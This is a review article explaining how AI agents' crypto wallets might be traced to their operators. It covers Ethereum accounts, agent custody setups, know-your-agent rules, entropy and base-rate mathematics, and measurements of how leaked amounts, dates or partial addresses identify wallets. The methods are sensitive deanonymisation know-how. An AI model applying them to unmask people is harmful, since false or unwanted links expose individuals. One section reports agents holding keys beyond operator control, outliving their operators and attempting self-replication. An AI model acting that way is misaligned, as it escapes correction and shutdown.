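# Linking pseudonymous AI agent wallets to their human operators: deanonymisation methods and know-your-agent rules

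## Wallets, agents, operators and the idea of knowing your agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys and runs it. Some operators give their agents a cryptocurrency wallet, the keys and software that control one or more addresses on a blockchain, which is a public record of payments that many independent computers maintain together. The agent can then buy data, pay another program for a service or trade tokens. Anyone can see these payments, but the record does not name the operator. Researchers have spent years connecting the addresses of human users to the people behind them, a practice called linkage, and companies and regulators now want to know who is responsible for an agent.

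### What an address gives away

Ethereum, a large blockchain that also runs programs, has two kinds of account. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's official documentation, whoever has the private key, a very long secret number, controls an externally owned account (EOA). A contract account has no private key, and the code of a smart contract, a program on the blockchain, controls it. To create an EOA, software picks a random private key, computes a public key from it, and takes the last 20 bytes of a hash (a fixed-length digest) of that public key. Those bytes, with a short prefix, are the 42-character address. Creating an EOA costs nothing, and a person or a program can create as many as they like.

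Nobody asks the user for a name, but the address builds up a public history. The ledger shows its balance, the number of transactions it has sent, and each transaction's recipient, amount, fee and block, which gives the time. Anyone can read all of this years later with a block explorer, a website for searching the ledger. For this reason, Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026), in *Pseudonymity at Risk*, call public blockchains pseudonymous and not fully anonymous. Anonymous payments could not be tied to one another, whereas an address works like a pen name that connects everything its user does under it. Privacy then depends on keeping the address separate from the person's identity, because a single correct link exposes the address's whole history, including payments made long before anyone began investigating.

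### How an agent comes to sign

A payment from an externally owned account (EOA) must be signed with the account's private key, so the operator has to decide where to store that key.

The crudest option is to give the private key to the agent's program. Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, writes that developers without a wallet made for agents can end up writing private keys directly into their code. Circle sells such wallets, so it has some interest in saying this, but independent papers also criticise the practice. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) calls it a poor fit for autonomous software because anyone who has the key can control the account alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that ordinary key management assumes a human user who can recognise and resist a scam.

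In a smart account, a program controls the money, rather than a key alone. Plain EOAs accept one signature scheme and no custom rules (Xia, Li and colleagues, *Toward Web 4.0*, 2026), and the key holder must sign every transaction individually. Under ERC-4337, the dominant standard for smart accounts, an agent submits requests to a separate queue, and a service called a bundler collects them and executes them in batches through one shared contract. Creating a basic account of this type uses 381,489 units of gas, the unit of computation Ethereum charges for, or about 18 times as much as a plain transfer. A later change to the network, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary EOA use contract code as well.

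Safe, a widely used smart account, moves money only when enough of its listed owners have signed. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how an add-on module can let an agent act alone within spending limits, approved recipients and time windows, while larger payments still need the human owners' signatures. The owner list is part of a public contract and may include the operator's address. Under ERC-4337, the bundler submits the outer transaction, so a careless reader of the ledger could attribute the agent's payment to the bundler.

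The operator can also leave the key with a wallet company. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, offers a wallet that keeps private keys in Coinbase's own infrastructure. The agent logs in with a one-time code sent to an email address, and Coinbase checks each transfer against spending limits and US sanctions lists before submitting it. Circle's *Agent Wallets* split the key into two shares, both of which are needed to sign, and the agent sees neither. Circle says it cannot move funds without the user's authorisation. It caps each wallet at 100 USDC a month unless the operator sets other limits, and confirms every policy change with an emailed code. The wallet company therefore has a record linking an email address to the wallet address, and this link does not appear on the ledger.

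### One payment, from instruction to ledger

Gong gives the example of a person at an investment firm who tells an agent to watch a risky position and, if needed, buy fresh price data from approved sellers under a spending cap. When the position turns volatile, the agent requests a price feed and receives a machine-readable quote. It checks the seller against the approved list and the fee against the cap, then decides to pay in a stablecoin, a token pegged to an ordinary currency.

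The agent's logs contain the instruction and the reasoning, and if an outside company serves the language model, that company's logs probably do too. None of this is on the blockchain yet.

Next, the wallet software fills in a transaction. *Transactions*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, lists the fields: the sender's address, the recipient's address, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency), a serial number, limits on the fee, and an optional data field. In a stablecoin payment, the recipient field holds the address of the token's contract, and the actual payee and sum go in the data field, where anyone who knows the format can decode them. The network sets a base fee, but the sender chooses the tip and the ceiling, and these choices can form a recognisable habit. The software signs the transaction with the private key and broadcasts it. The transaction waits in a pool until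 a validator, one of the computers that extend the ledger, includes it in a block. Once the network marks the block as final, reversing the payment would take an attack costing many billions of dollars.

Once the payment is complete, the public can see only that one address paid another a certain sum at a certain time. They cannot see the person, the instruction or the reason behind the purchase, or whether a language model was involved. Gong wants firms to keep an "evidence envelope" that links the mandate, the budget and the quote to the payment and the delivery receipt, but no common standard for one exists.

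### Who stands behind the wallet

Several parties were involved in that payment. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines the operator as the party that builds and deploys the agent, controls its objectives, prompts and tools, and holds the account with the company serving the model. The other parties are easy to mistake for the operator.

| Party | Part in the agent's work | What it can usually see |
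|---|---|---|
| Operator | Deploys the agent and sets its objectives, prompts and tools | Nearly everything, if it keeps logs |
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Little or nothing, if another company serves the model |
| Model provider | Runs the model and answers the agent's calls | Inputs, outputs, times and the customer account |
| Hosting company | Runs the machine on which the agent's program sits | The customer account and the machine's activity |
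| Wallet provider | Keeps the key or part of it, and enforces limits | The login, the address and the transfer requests |
| Beneficiary | Receives the profit or the service | Possibly only the money arriving |

The developer and the provider of a model are often the same company, as with OpenAI or Anthropic. But services such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that others trained, and an operator with enough hardware can run a model privately, so no provider sees the calls.

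Tracing an agent's earnings to their beneficiary will often identify whoever is responsible, since many operators run agents for their own profit, but it can also mislead. *VET Your Agent* (2025) mentions GAME, a framework in which people can co-own an agent through tokens while the operator keeps control of its execution. A token holder might therefore share in the profit without having any say over what the agent does. Technical control alone does not establish legal responsibility either. Gong places that responsibility with the principal, the person or institution for whom the agent acts, and does not treat the agent as a legal person.

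Chocron and colleagues point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans. Agents use many of the same accounts, networks and communication systems, and leave much the same metadata. Identifying an agent's operator is difficult because different parties hold different pieces of the evidence. Someone harmed by an agent can see its behaviour but not the customer account. The model provider can see the account but not what the agent did in the outside world, and it has no efficient way of telling which of its many sessions a complaint concerns.

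### Automation is not independence

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments but does not make the agent autonomous. The wallet removes the human approval step from each payment, which ordinary centralised payment systems can also do. It provides neither intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, nor execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Blockchain developers usually mean the second when they call an agent autonomous. The survey lists as a misconception the claim, often made by firms that sell agent wallets, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can now earn, spend and "survive" on its own.

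Even after an agent gets a wallet, its operator can still switch off the server, rewrite the prompt or withdraw the agent's access to the key. *VET Your Agent* sets a minimum condition for real autonomy, which is that the host cannot override or impersonate the agent. Outsiders can also block an agent's stablecoins, because the big issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. If agents with wallets still depend on somebody, attribution is somewhat easier because there is somebody to find.

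However, an agent can generate its own key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Nobody, including the deployer, can then extract the key or sign in the agent's place. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls such agents sovereign and gives the example of Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. According to the paper, a principal still sets the objective and takes the surplus.

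*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers, as a near-term possibility, agents that earn enough to keep running after the operator has lost interest or disappeared. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which models could copy themselves on one machine but failed to replicate onto outside infrastructure, and identity verification was among their difficulties. If an agent does get that far, the ledger might still lead back to whoever launched it, but that person might not be able to stop it.

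### Knowing the customer and knowing the agent

Banks and exchanges must establish who their customers are before doing business with them. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks typically mean collecting a name and identity documents, finding out who owns a company that wants an account, comparing the names with sanctions lists, and watching later transactions for signs of money laundering. Gong notes that in traditional finance a software agent therefore cannot act as a counterparty until some person or firm has gone through onboarding. On a public blockchain, an agent can transact without that step. Guidance from 2013 by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treats businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not those who only use it. Allen and colleagues observe that regulation has consequently applied mainly at the points where people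 move between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. An address can be used for trading for a long time without its funds passing through any of these points.

Know your agent (KYA) is the proposal to apply similar checks to software. *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026), a trade-press introduction in Biometric Update, describes KYC as establishing a person's identity, authorisations and permissions, and KYA as establishing an agent's. Gong's version is more demanding. It covers the agent's persistent identifier, its operator and the legal person behind it, as well as what the agent can do, what it may do, what evidence connects an action to an instruction, and who can stop the agent or settle a dispute. Gong separates ability from permission because an agent that is technically able to sign a transaction may not have been authorised to do so. KYC has no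 close counterpart to most of this. The operator's name is only one item in KYA, but the rest is of little use to an injured party who cannot identify the operator.

### Declared and inferred identity

An operator can declare its name by registering the agent or by signing a statement that ties a wallet to a person or company. An honest operator can do this easily, and it may be enough to identify them. But the declaration's reliability depends on who checks it. Allen and colleagues make this complaint about the profiles that agents publish to advertise their skills, which are "fundamentally self-claims" until somebody vouches for them. An operator with something to hide can give a false name or none, and can replace a compromised address with a new one for free.

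The other way is for an outsider to infer the name from traces: payments on the ledger, the agent's public posts, or a service company's records. Inference from public traces needs no cooperation from the operator, who may never find out about it. Smirnov and colleagues stress that the linking they study involves no contact with the target and leaves no sign on the blockchain. However, the result is usually a ranking or a probability, and a wrong answer links the agent to a real person who has nothing to do with it. The two approaches can also work together, since checking a declared operator against the traces (verification) is a narrower task than searching for an unknown one among millions of candidates (identification).

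The inferential methods were developed around human behaviour. *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020), an early study of Ethereum, profiled users by the time of day they were active and the fees they chose. Other methods rely on people talking about their trades or reusing phrases. *Transactions* still describes an externally owned account as "an account managed by a human". An agent can run at any hour, and its operator can give it a fresh address for every job. Circle sponsors the network fees on its agent wallets, so the fee settings there presumably reflect Circle's software more than anyone's preferences. But a person wrote the prompt, picked the spending cap and sent the first money, and any of those choices might reveal that person's habits. It is unclear how much of the older evidence still applies when software is acting, and whether it would be strong enough to support a rule that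 every agent must have a known operator.

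## Theory: how much information it takes to link a wallet to a person

Whether a post or a habit exposes a wallet depends on how many other wallets fit it equally well. Researchers call the candidates that fit the evidence the anonymity set, and measure a piece of evidence by how much it shrinks that set. The calculation is the same for an agent's wallet as for a person's, but some of its assumptions don't hold well for agents.

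### Counting candidates in bits

Smirnov and colleagues start with every EOA that had ever been active on Ethereum by the end of 2024, which comes to 216,376,711. To an investigator who knows nothing about the target, each of these is as good a candidate as any other. A yes-or-no question that splits the candidates into equal halves removes one bit of uncertainty. The number of such questions needed to get down to a single account is therefore

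log₂ 216,376,711 ≈ 27.69 bits.

An off-chain cue is information from outside the blockchain, such as a post about a trade, that an investigator can match to on-chain records. If a cue leaves k candidates out of N, the uncertainty falls from log₂ N to log₂ k. The difference is the cue's information gain:

gain = log₂ N − log₂ k = log₂(N/k).

A cue that fits 1,000 accounts provides 17.7 bits and leaves about 10 still to find. Knowing part of an address also provides bits. Each character of an Ethereum address has sixteen possible values, and hashing spreads them evenly, so knowing two characters narrows the candidates to one account in 256, which provides 8 bits, and knowing two more provides another 8.

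The gains can be added in this example because the start of an address doesn't help predict its end. If two independent cues leave k₀ and k₁ candidates, about k₀k₁/N accounts should fit both. Suppose one cue fits a million accounts (7.8 bits) and another fits 200,000 (10.1 bits). If they are independent, about 924 accounts fit both, and the joint gain is 17.8 bits. But if the cues are "has used USDT" and "has used USDC", two popular stablecoins, many accounts will fit both. If the real overlap is 50,000 accounts, the joint gain is only 12.1 bits, and an investigator who added the two gains would underestimate the size of the anonymity set by a factor of 54.

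Smirnov and colleagues measure this error as the sum of the separate gains minus the joint gain. The error is positive when the cues partly repeat the same information. It is negative when fewer accounts fit both cues than expected by chance, so the pair narrows the search by more than the two separate gains combined.

A cue's mean gain does not show how many people it identifies, because it is a mean of logarithms. A cue that leaves one candidate in half of all cases and a million in the other half identifies half the people it is applied to, yet it has the same mean gain as a cue that always leaves 1,000 candidates and so identifies nobody.

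The starting figure of 27.69 bits is also based on an incomplete count of wallets. The 216 million accounts counted are all EOAs, so they exclude an agent's smart account, although they may include the EOA of one of its listed owners. They also exclude accounts that became active after 2024.

### When some candidates are likelier than others

An investigator usually has some idea where to look. An account that has been silent since 2016 is a poor candidate for an agent deployed last month. Shannon entropy allows for such differences:

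H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that account i is the target. When all the probabilities are equal, H is log₂ N, and it falls as they concentrate on a few accounts. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011) traces its use as a measure of anonymity to two groups, Serjantov and Danezis and Diaz and colleagues, who proposed it independently. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015), a survey of such measures, interprets H as the number of bits an adversary still needs, and 2 to the power H as the effective size of the anonymity set.

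The survey also reports the criticism that entropy can overstate anonymity, which matters for a ledger with hundreds of millions of accounts. Suppose the evidence puts 90% of the probability on one account and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all the others. H is still 3.2 bits, as if about nine equally likely candidates remained, because the many very unlikely accounts raise it. Min-entropy, which considers only the most likely candidate, is 0.15 bits.

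Many linking methods rank candidates without assigning them probabilities. *Blockchain is Watching You* estimates the probabilities using accounts whose true partner is already known. It records where the true partner ranked each time and uses the distribution of those ranks as the probability distribution for new cases. The paper also warns against reporting only the uncertainty that remains, because that doesn't show how much the method narrowed the search. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 10 bits whether a method narrows a million users down to ten or a little-used mixer (a service that pools coins to hide where they came from) had only ten users to begin with.

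The popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ exceeds the world's population, holds only if the data are uniformly distributed, which they seldom are (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*). Rocher and colleagues measure identification by correctness, the average chance of picking the right record. If four people share the same details, each has a 25% chance of being picked correctly. In their model, data with 40 bits of entropy could identify from 45% to 99% of the world's population, depending on how heavy the tail of the distribution is. Payments probably have a heavy tail, with a few round sums that many people send and many odd sums that only one person ever sent. The odd sums raise average correctness, while everyone who sent a round sum stays hidden.

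Rocher and colleagues also show that accuracy in small tests can be a poor guide to accuracy in large pools. They forecast that a technique with 99% accuracy among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right about 21% of the time among 10,000.

Linking everybody at once takes more information than linking one person. *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019) analyses two lists of n records in which every record has a partner on the other list. If the information that partners share exceeds log n by a margin that grows with n, a test that compares the records pair by pair can match nearly all of them. Matching every record correctly takes about 2 log n, because there are n² possible pairs and no false pair may be mistaken for a true one. With n equal to the number of Ethereum accounts, the two thresholds would be about 28 and 55 bits per pair. These figures are a rough guide at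 best, because the theorems concern very large lists and normally distributed features. There is also no complete list of operators to match against the ledger.

### Finding accounts from a portfolio

People who show off their investments online often give percentages, which hides how much money they have. Aghaee (2021), in *Identifying Blockchain-Based Cryptocurrency Accounts Using Investment Portfolios*, asks whether the percentages alone are enough to find the accounts. The portfolio is a list of shares, P = (α₁, …, αₘ), one for each of m cryptocurrencies, and the shares add up to 1. Aghaee assumes that nobody has more than one account in any currency, so an answer is a set of m accounts. Its score is

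score = m − Σ |αᵢ − bᵢ/B|,

where bᵢ is the balance of the account in currency i, converted into a common currency at the date of the portfolio, and B is the total of those balances. A perfect fit scores m.

If a portfolio is 50%, 30% and 20%, and three accounts hold $5,000, $3,050 and $1,980, the total is $10,030 and the actual shares are 49.85%, 30.41% and 19.74%. The deviations add up to about 0.008, and the score is 2.992 out of 3.

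Scoring every combination of accounts would take far too long, so Aghaee drops the empty accounts and sorts the rest by balance. The search uses each account in the currency with the fewest accounts as an anchor and calculates what the matching accounts in the other currencies should hold. For an anchor of 5,000 in the first currency, the targets are 3,000 and 2,000. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the sorted list, finds the accounts with exactly the target balance or, if there are none, the nearest account on each side. With three currencies, this usually leaves four combinations per anchor to score. The program discards combinations that score below a chosen threshold and returns the best one after trying every anchor. For m currencies with n accounts each, the running time grows roughly as m·n log n, which is manageable even for large ledgers.

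The score depends only on the ratios between balances, not on their size. Three accounts holding 500, 300 and 200 dollars score a perfect 3, as do three holding 5 million, 3 million and 2 million. Either set would outscore accounts holding 5,000, 3,050 and 1,980 dollars, so a method that maximises the score would choose a stranger's accounts even if those belong to the person who posted. With a single currency, every account matches perfectly because its balance is 100% of the total, and Aghaee reports that the method cannot work in that case.

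On a real ledger, many unrelated combinations of accounts would fit the posted ratios by chance. Suppose that each of three currencies has a million funded accounts, and that for any account in the first currency (the anchor), one account in a thousand in each of the other two is close enough to the right ratio. Each anchor then has 1,000 × 1,000 fitting pairs, which makes a trillion fitting combinations across the million anchors. If the post also gave the total value, and this ruled out all but one anchor in a thousand, a billion combinations would remain. The target is much easier to identify if one Ethereum address holds all three tokens, because the investigator can then test single addresses. Two ratios that each fit one address in a thousand would leave about 216 of 216 million addresses, provided that the ratios are independent.

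Aghaee had no real accounts with known owners and tested the idea in BlockSim, a transaction simulator. The simulation ran for up to 1,000 turns with five invented currencies. New users arrived at a steadily changing rate, and every turn each user sent a random portion of their balance to a random account in the same currency. For portfolios of different sizes, Aghaee reports the score divided by m and a "missing rate", the share of cases in which the search found no solution. Both improved as the number of currencies rose.

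Neither result shows whether the search found the right accounts. The missing rate counts any solution as a hit, including the stranger with 500, 300 and 200, even though BlockSim stores the owner of every account and could have been used to check. The improvement in the score is also partly arithmetic. The deviations can never add up to more than 2, so the score divided by m cannot fall below 1 − 2/m, which is 0.33 with three currencies and 0.6 with five, however wrong the answer is. People also do not move random fractions of their money to random accounts. The paper therefore offers a way of listing candidates that takes little computation, but no evidence about how often the top candidate is correct. For future work, Aghaee suggests dropping the limit of one account per currency and returning probabilities instead of a single answer.

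### What happens when the operator is not in the pool

All these calculations take for granted that the target is somewhere among the candidates. An investigator who compares an agent's wallet with a million social-media accounts cannot rely on that, since the operator may never have posted anything. The share of searched-for accounts that do have a true match in the pool is the base rate, π. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a study of linking accounts by their text, give a formula for its effect on precision, the share of proposed links that are correct:

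precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of accounts with a match for which the method returns the right candidate. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of accounts with a match for which it returns a wrong candidate. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of accounts without a match for which it returns a candidate anyway. In the remaining cases, the method returns no candidate. The numerator is therefore the proportion of all searches that return the right candidate, and the denominator is the proportion that return any candidate.

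Suppose a method has a TPR of 0.5, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.01, and an investigator runs it on 10,000 agents.

| Base rate π | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 300 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 140 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 104 | 32% |
| 0.001 | 5 | about 100 | 5% |

The method has the same error rates in every row. At a base rate of 0.01, only 100 of the agents have an operator in the pool, and the method names 50 of these correctly and 5 wrongly. It also names an innocent person for 99 of the other 9,900 agents, so it makes more false identifications than correct ones. Raising precision to 80% at that base rate would require an FPIR below 0.08%, less than a twelfth of the 1% used here.

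Each of the three rates depends either only on accounts with a match or only on accounts without one, so they can be measured without knowing the base rate π. A researcher can measure them once and then calculate the precision for any value of π, which Lermen and colleagues note is usually unknown in practice. Many tests include only accounts that have a match. These tests correspond to the top row of the table and cannot measure FPIR.

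### Checking one name against searching for one

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, Grother, Micheals and Phillips treat verification and identification as cases of one general task, searching a list of candidates that may or may not include the target. Verification is the case where the list has only one candidate.

The cost of a longer list is easy to work out. Let f be the chance that one comparison with the wrong person produces a match. (Researchers in face recognition call this the false match rate too, but it refers to a single comparison and is not the FMR in the precision formula.) NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a paper from the US standards institute, gives the chance of at least one false match in a search of N people who are all wrong:

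FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N·f, when N·f is small.

If f is one in a million, a false match is very unlikely when checking one name. The chance of at least one false match rises to about 1% in a search of 10,000 candidates and 63% in a search of a million. A search of all 216 million Ethereum accounts would produce about 216 false matches on average. Holding the risk at 1% requires an f of one in a hundred when checking one name, which corresponds to 6.6 bits of evidence. The full search requires an f of about one in 21.6 billion, or 34.3 bits. The difference is log₂ N, or 27.69 bits.

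NIST adds that the formula does not describe every search program, because some adjust their scores so that false positives do not increase with the size of the list. False matches also tend to be more common among faces of people of the same age, sex and origin, and probably among wallets that run on the same software.

The forensic literature arrives at a similar result from the suspect's side. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, analyse the "island problem". A culprit on an island has some trait, each of the N other islanders has it with probability p, and the police test one islander at random and find the trait. The expected number of people with the trait is 1 + Np, and only one of them is the culprit, so the probability that the police have the right person is

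1/(1 + Np).

A cue that fits one account in a thousand provides about ten bits of information. If an account picked at random from the 216 million matches the cue, the chance that it is the right one is about one in 216,000. Suppose instead that a registration names the operator and that, before looking at the wallet, the investigator thinks the name is as likely to be right as wrong. Slooten and Meester use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, here 1,000. A match on the same cue then raises the odds from even to 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.9% that the name is right.

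Verification needs little additional information because the registration has already supplied most of it. This advantage disappears if the registration is worthless, or if the investigator found the name by searching a million accounts for the best fit and then "verified" it with the same cue used to select it.

For a search that produces exactly one match in a database of n people, Slooten and Meester derive the odds that this person is the right one as

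q / ((1 − q)·n·p),

where q is the prior probability that the culprit is in the database at all. With a million people and a cue that fits one in a million, np is 1, and the match leaves the odds at q/(1 − q). If there was a 10% chance that the operator was in the database, there is a 10% chance that the single match is the operator. A larger database can make things worse. Doubling this one to two million and raising q to 15% would lower the figure to about 8%, since the new entries add more chance matches than likely operators.

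This mistake came up in *People v. Collins*, a California case from 1968. The prosecution estimated that only one couple in twelve million would match the witnesses' description, and the jury convicted the defendants. A later ruling overturned the verdict, essentially because of the statistics. With twelve million other couples in the population, the island formula would give a 50% probability that the defendants were guilty.

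The theory gives two further reasons to avoid confident claims about agents. First, uncertainty about p weakens the evidence. If the standard deviation of p is σ, the formula becomes 1/(1 + N(p + σ²/p)), so an error as large as the estimate has the same effect as doubling p. Estimates of how rare a habit is come mostly from human wallets and may be wrong by at least that much for agents. Second, Slooten and Meester's basic version assumes that the culprit certainly has the trait. If an agent shows its operator's habit only half the time, a match is half as strong as evidence, and the absence of a match halves the odds but doesn't rule the operator out.

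### One operator, many wallets

Smirnov and colleagues assume that each user has a single EOA and leave users with several to future work. This simplification is tolerable for human users. *Blockchain is Watching You* observes that Ethereum practically forces people to reuse addresses, because whatever remains after a payment stays in the sending account, and that people tend to keep only a handful. Still, some of the public names in its dataset led to several addresses. An operator who gives each agent, or even each job, a new wallet may have hundreds.

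Strict matching then fails because it keeps only the accounts that fit every cue. If an operator mentions a trade made by one wallet and a token held by another, it rejects both. The remaining set may be empty, or it may contain one stranger's account that happens to fit both cues, which would look the same as a successful identification. Smirnov and colleagues also describe a version that adds up weighted points for each cue an account fits, which would at least keep the operator's wallets on the list.

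Portfolio matching has the same weakness. If someone with holdings of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 moves $1,000 of the first to a second account, the remaining balances score 2.889, well below many chance combinations.

Running many wallets also changes the bit count, and not always in the operator's favour. Finding any one of an operator's 100 wallets takes log₂(N/100), or about 21 bits, almost 7 fewer than finding a particular wallet. Finding all 100 without using payments between them would take around 22 bits per wallet. In practice, a new wallet needs funding, and a payment from another of the operator's wallets can link the two immediately. N counts addresses, so if people had ten each on average, there would be about 22 million people, and singling one out would take 24.4 bits.

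Independence is probably the assumption that fails most often. A hundred wallets that run the same program will act at similar times and choose similar fees, so the hundredth adds almost no information beyond the first. If thousands of other operators use that program, the shared pattern identifies the software and not the person. The precision formula also treats every wallet as an independent search, but searches for wallets with the same operator tend to succeed or fail together. A test on 10,000 wallets from 20 operators is therefore closer to 20 trials than to 10,000. If an investigator groups the wallets correctly but attaches the wrong person's name to the group, that person is blamed for all of them.

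## Measurements on Ethereum: linking human users' wallets to what they say online

In October 2022, the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency platform Celsius Network led to the release of spreadsheets listing customers' names beside their deposits and withdrawals. The spreadsheets hid the wallet addresses and gave only the date of each transaction, but they kept the exact amounts. Reddit users soon noticed that anyone could search for those amounts on the public ledger. Smirnov and colleagues study disclosures of this kind, from leaked records to boasts on social media, and count how many Ethereum accounts match each one. An earlier paper, *Blockchain is Watching You*, tries to recognise a person's second wallet from how they use it, without relying on such disclosures.

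### Kinds of cue

Smirnov and colleagues sort off-chain cues into those that describe a single transaction and those that describe the whole account. Transaction cues are the time, token, quantity, value in ordinary money, fee, other party and identifying hash. Account cues include the date the account was first active, the tokens it holds, its balance and the services it uses.

How much a cue can reveal depends first on the type of data. Addresses and transaction hashes are practically unique. Quantities could be unique too, but people favour round numbers, so "1 ether" matches many people, while "1.502 ether" may match hardly anyone. A time narrows the search more when the network had few transactions, so dates from Ethereum's early years reveal more than recent ones. A token's name reveals little if everybody uses the token.

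The cue also has to be exact and credible. An odd amount loses most of its usefulness once the poster rounds it, and a verified leak deserves more trust than a stranger's claim to have made a large trade.

### Matching exact and inexact statements

Smirnov and colleagues use strict matching, or intersection, for all their measurements because it is fast and directly gives the number of remaining candidates. However, a single false cue removes the right account. If each cue has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the right account survives five cues 59% of the time and ten cues 35% of the time.

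Weighted scoring tolerates such errors, and proximity matching extends it by giving partial credit for near misses:

score = Σ wᵢ · simᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of cue i and simᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the account fits it.

The paper's example is a post by someone who started buying the token LINK a year ago, kept adding to it, and bought close to 1,000 more last week. In an account's score, the token has a weight of 0.4, the amount 0.25, the time of the latest transfer 0.2 and the age of the account 0.15. An amount within 10% of 1,000 earns full credit, and one within 50% earns half. The corresponding limits are one day and seven days for the time, and three months and six months either side of a year for the age. Five invented accounts score as follows.

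| Account | Sent LINK | Amount | Days off | Age in months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1,020 | 1 | 11 | 1.000 |
| B | yes | 1,400 | 0 | 12 | 0.875 |
| C | yes | 980 | 5 | 15 | 0.900 |
| D | yes | 600 | 2 | 24 | 0.625 |
| E | no | 1,000 | 0 | 12 | 0.600 |

Account B, for instance, scores 0.4 + 0.125 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.875. If an investigator took the post literally and required exactly 1,000 LINK exactly a week earlier, no account in the table would qualify. Proximity matching keeps A, B and C as candidates and ranks A first.

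The ranking depends on the chosen weights. Account E never sent any LINK, so its 1,000 units must have been of something else, yet it ranks just behind D. Moving 0.05 of the weight from the token to the amount would put E ahead of D, with 0.65 against 0.60. A score of 1.000 is not a probability. Many accounts on the real ledger might reach it, and the paper does not count them or test the method on people whose wallets are known.

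### What a single fact is worth

Smirnov and colleagues measured each type of cue on its own by drawing many random instances of it, such as a particular day or token, and counting the accounts that fit. The table gives the average gain in bits and converts it into the typical number of accounts that remain from the original 216 million.

| Known fact | Average gain (bits) | Accounts typically left |
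|---|---|---|
| Month of a transaction | 5.79 | 3.9 million |
| Day | 9.82 | 240,000 |
| Hour | 13.91 | 14,000 |
| Token with over 100,000 users | 8.36 | 660,000 |
| Token with 10,000–100,000 users | 13.07 | 25,000 |
| Token with 5,000–10,000 users | 14.93 | 6,900 |
| Exact quantity transferred | 24.66 | 8 |

The exact quantity matches only one account in 70% of cases. For the overall average to be 24.66 bits, the other 30%, presumably mostly round sums, must typically match about 1,100 accounts, so the typical figure of eight accounts describes almost none of the cases. Approximate quantities give far less information than exact ones.

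Part of an address can also identify an account. People sometimes post screenshots that hide only the middle of an address. In a test by Smirnov and colleagues, the first four and last four characters singled out the account in 99.8% of trials. That figure is probably a little too high, because they used a 1% random sample of addresses to save computing time, and a smaller sample contains fewer addresses with the same visible characters. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so among all 216 million accounts, roughly 5% should share theirs with at least one other.

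Weaker facts can be more useful in pairs. The day of an account's first transaction and two characters of its address together gave 19.2 bits of information, which leaves about 359 possible accounts. Other pairs overlap heavily. For example, somebody who has deployed a smart contract has usually also made ten transactions, so learning the second fact after the first adds only 0.78 bits.

These pair figures describe combinations of facts, not the facts one real person would reveal. When the test combined an account's first day of activity with another active day, about half of the 1,000 trials fitted no account, as would happen if the two dates were drawn separately, because the "active" day would fall before the first day half the time. The averages exclude the trials with no match.

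### The Celsius simulation

For ethical reasons, Smirnov and colleagues did not open the leaked Celsius files. Instead, they took token transfers into 11 wallets that the block explorer Etherscan labels as belonging to Celsius, and treated the details of each transfer as if they had read them in the leak. They then counted how many depositors matched.

The day of the deposit singled out 0.01% of depositors, and the token singled out 0.09%. Together they singled out only 0.6% and typically left 52 candidates. The exact quantity alone singled out 75%. Adding the day raised this to 84.8%, and then adding the token raised it to 85.7%. The token adds so little because a quantity with many decimal places rarely occurs in two different tokens on the same day. The averages imply that most of the remaining 14% shared their details with only one or two other depositors.

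The conditions were nearly ideal for an investigator. Knowing that the target had paid Celsius ruled out most Ethereum wallets before any other cue was used. Every target was certain to be among the candidates, and the "leaked" amounts came from the ledger, so they matched it exactly. A company's real books may record a deposit after a fee or at a slightly different time. The simulation covers only tokens, not deposits of ether or bitcoin.

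The matching account may also not be the customer's own wallet. Platforms that hold customers' money often give each customer a separate deposit address and later move the funds into a main wallet. If Celsius did this, some of the accounts that paid its main wallets were its own deposit addresses, and the customer's wallet was one payment further back. An investigator could often trace that extra payment, but the 85.7% does not account for errors in doing so.

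Even so, the result is strong evidence that deleting the addresses from a company's customer file gives little protection in a leak if the exact amounts stay in. Social media posts are harder to link to wallets, because people round their figures and leave out dates.

### Ten dates or ten tokens

An investigator who doesn't know an exact amount may still collect several vaguer facts about the same person. Smirnov and colleagues tested two kinds of these facts. In the first test, the investigator knows some of the dates in 2024 on which an account sent a transaction. In the second, the investigator knows some of the common tokens, those with more than 50,000 users, that the account has ever sent.

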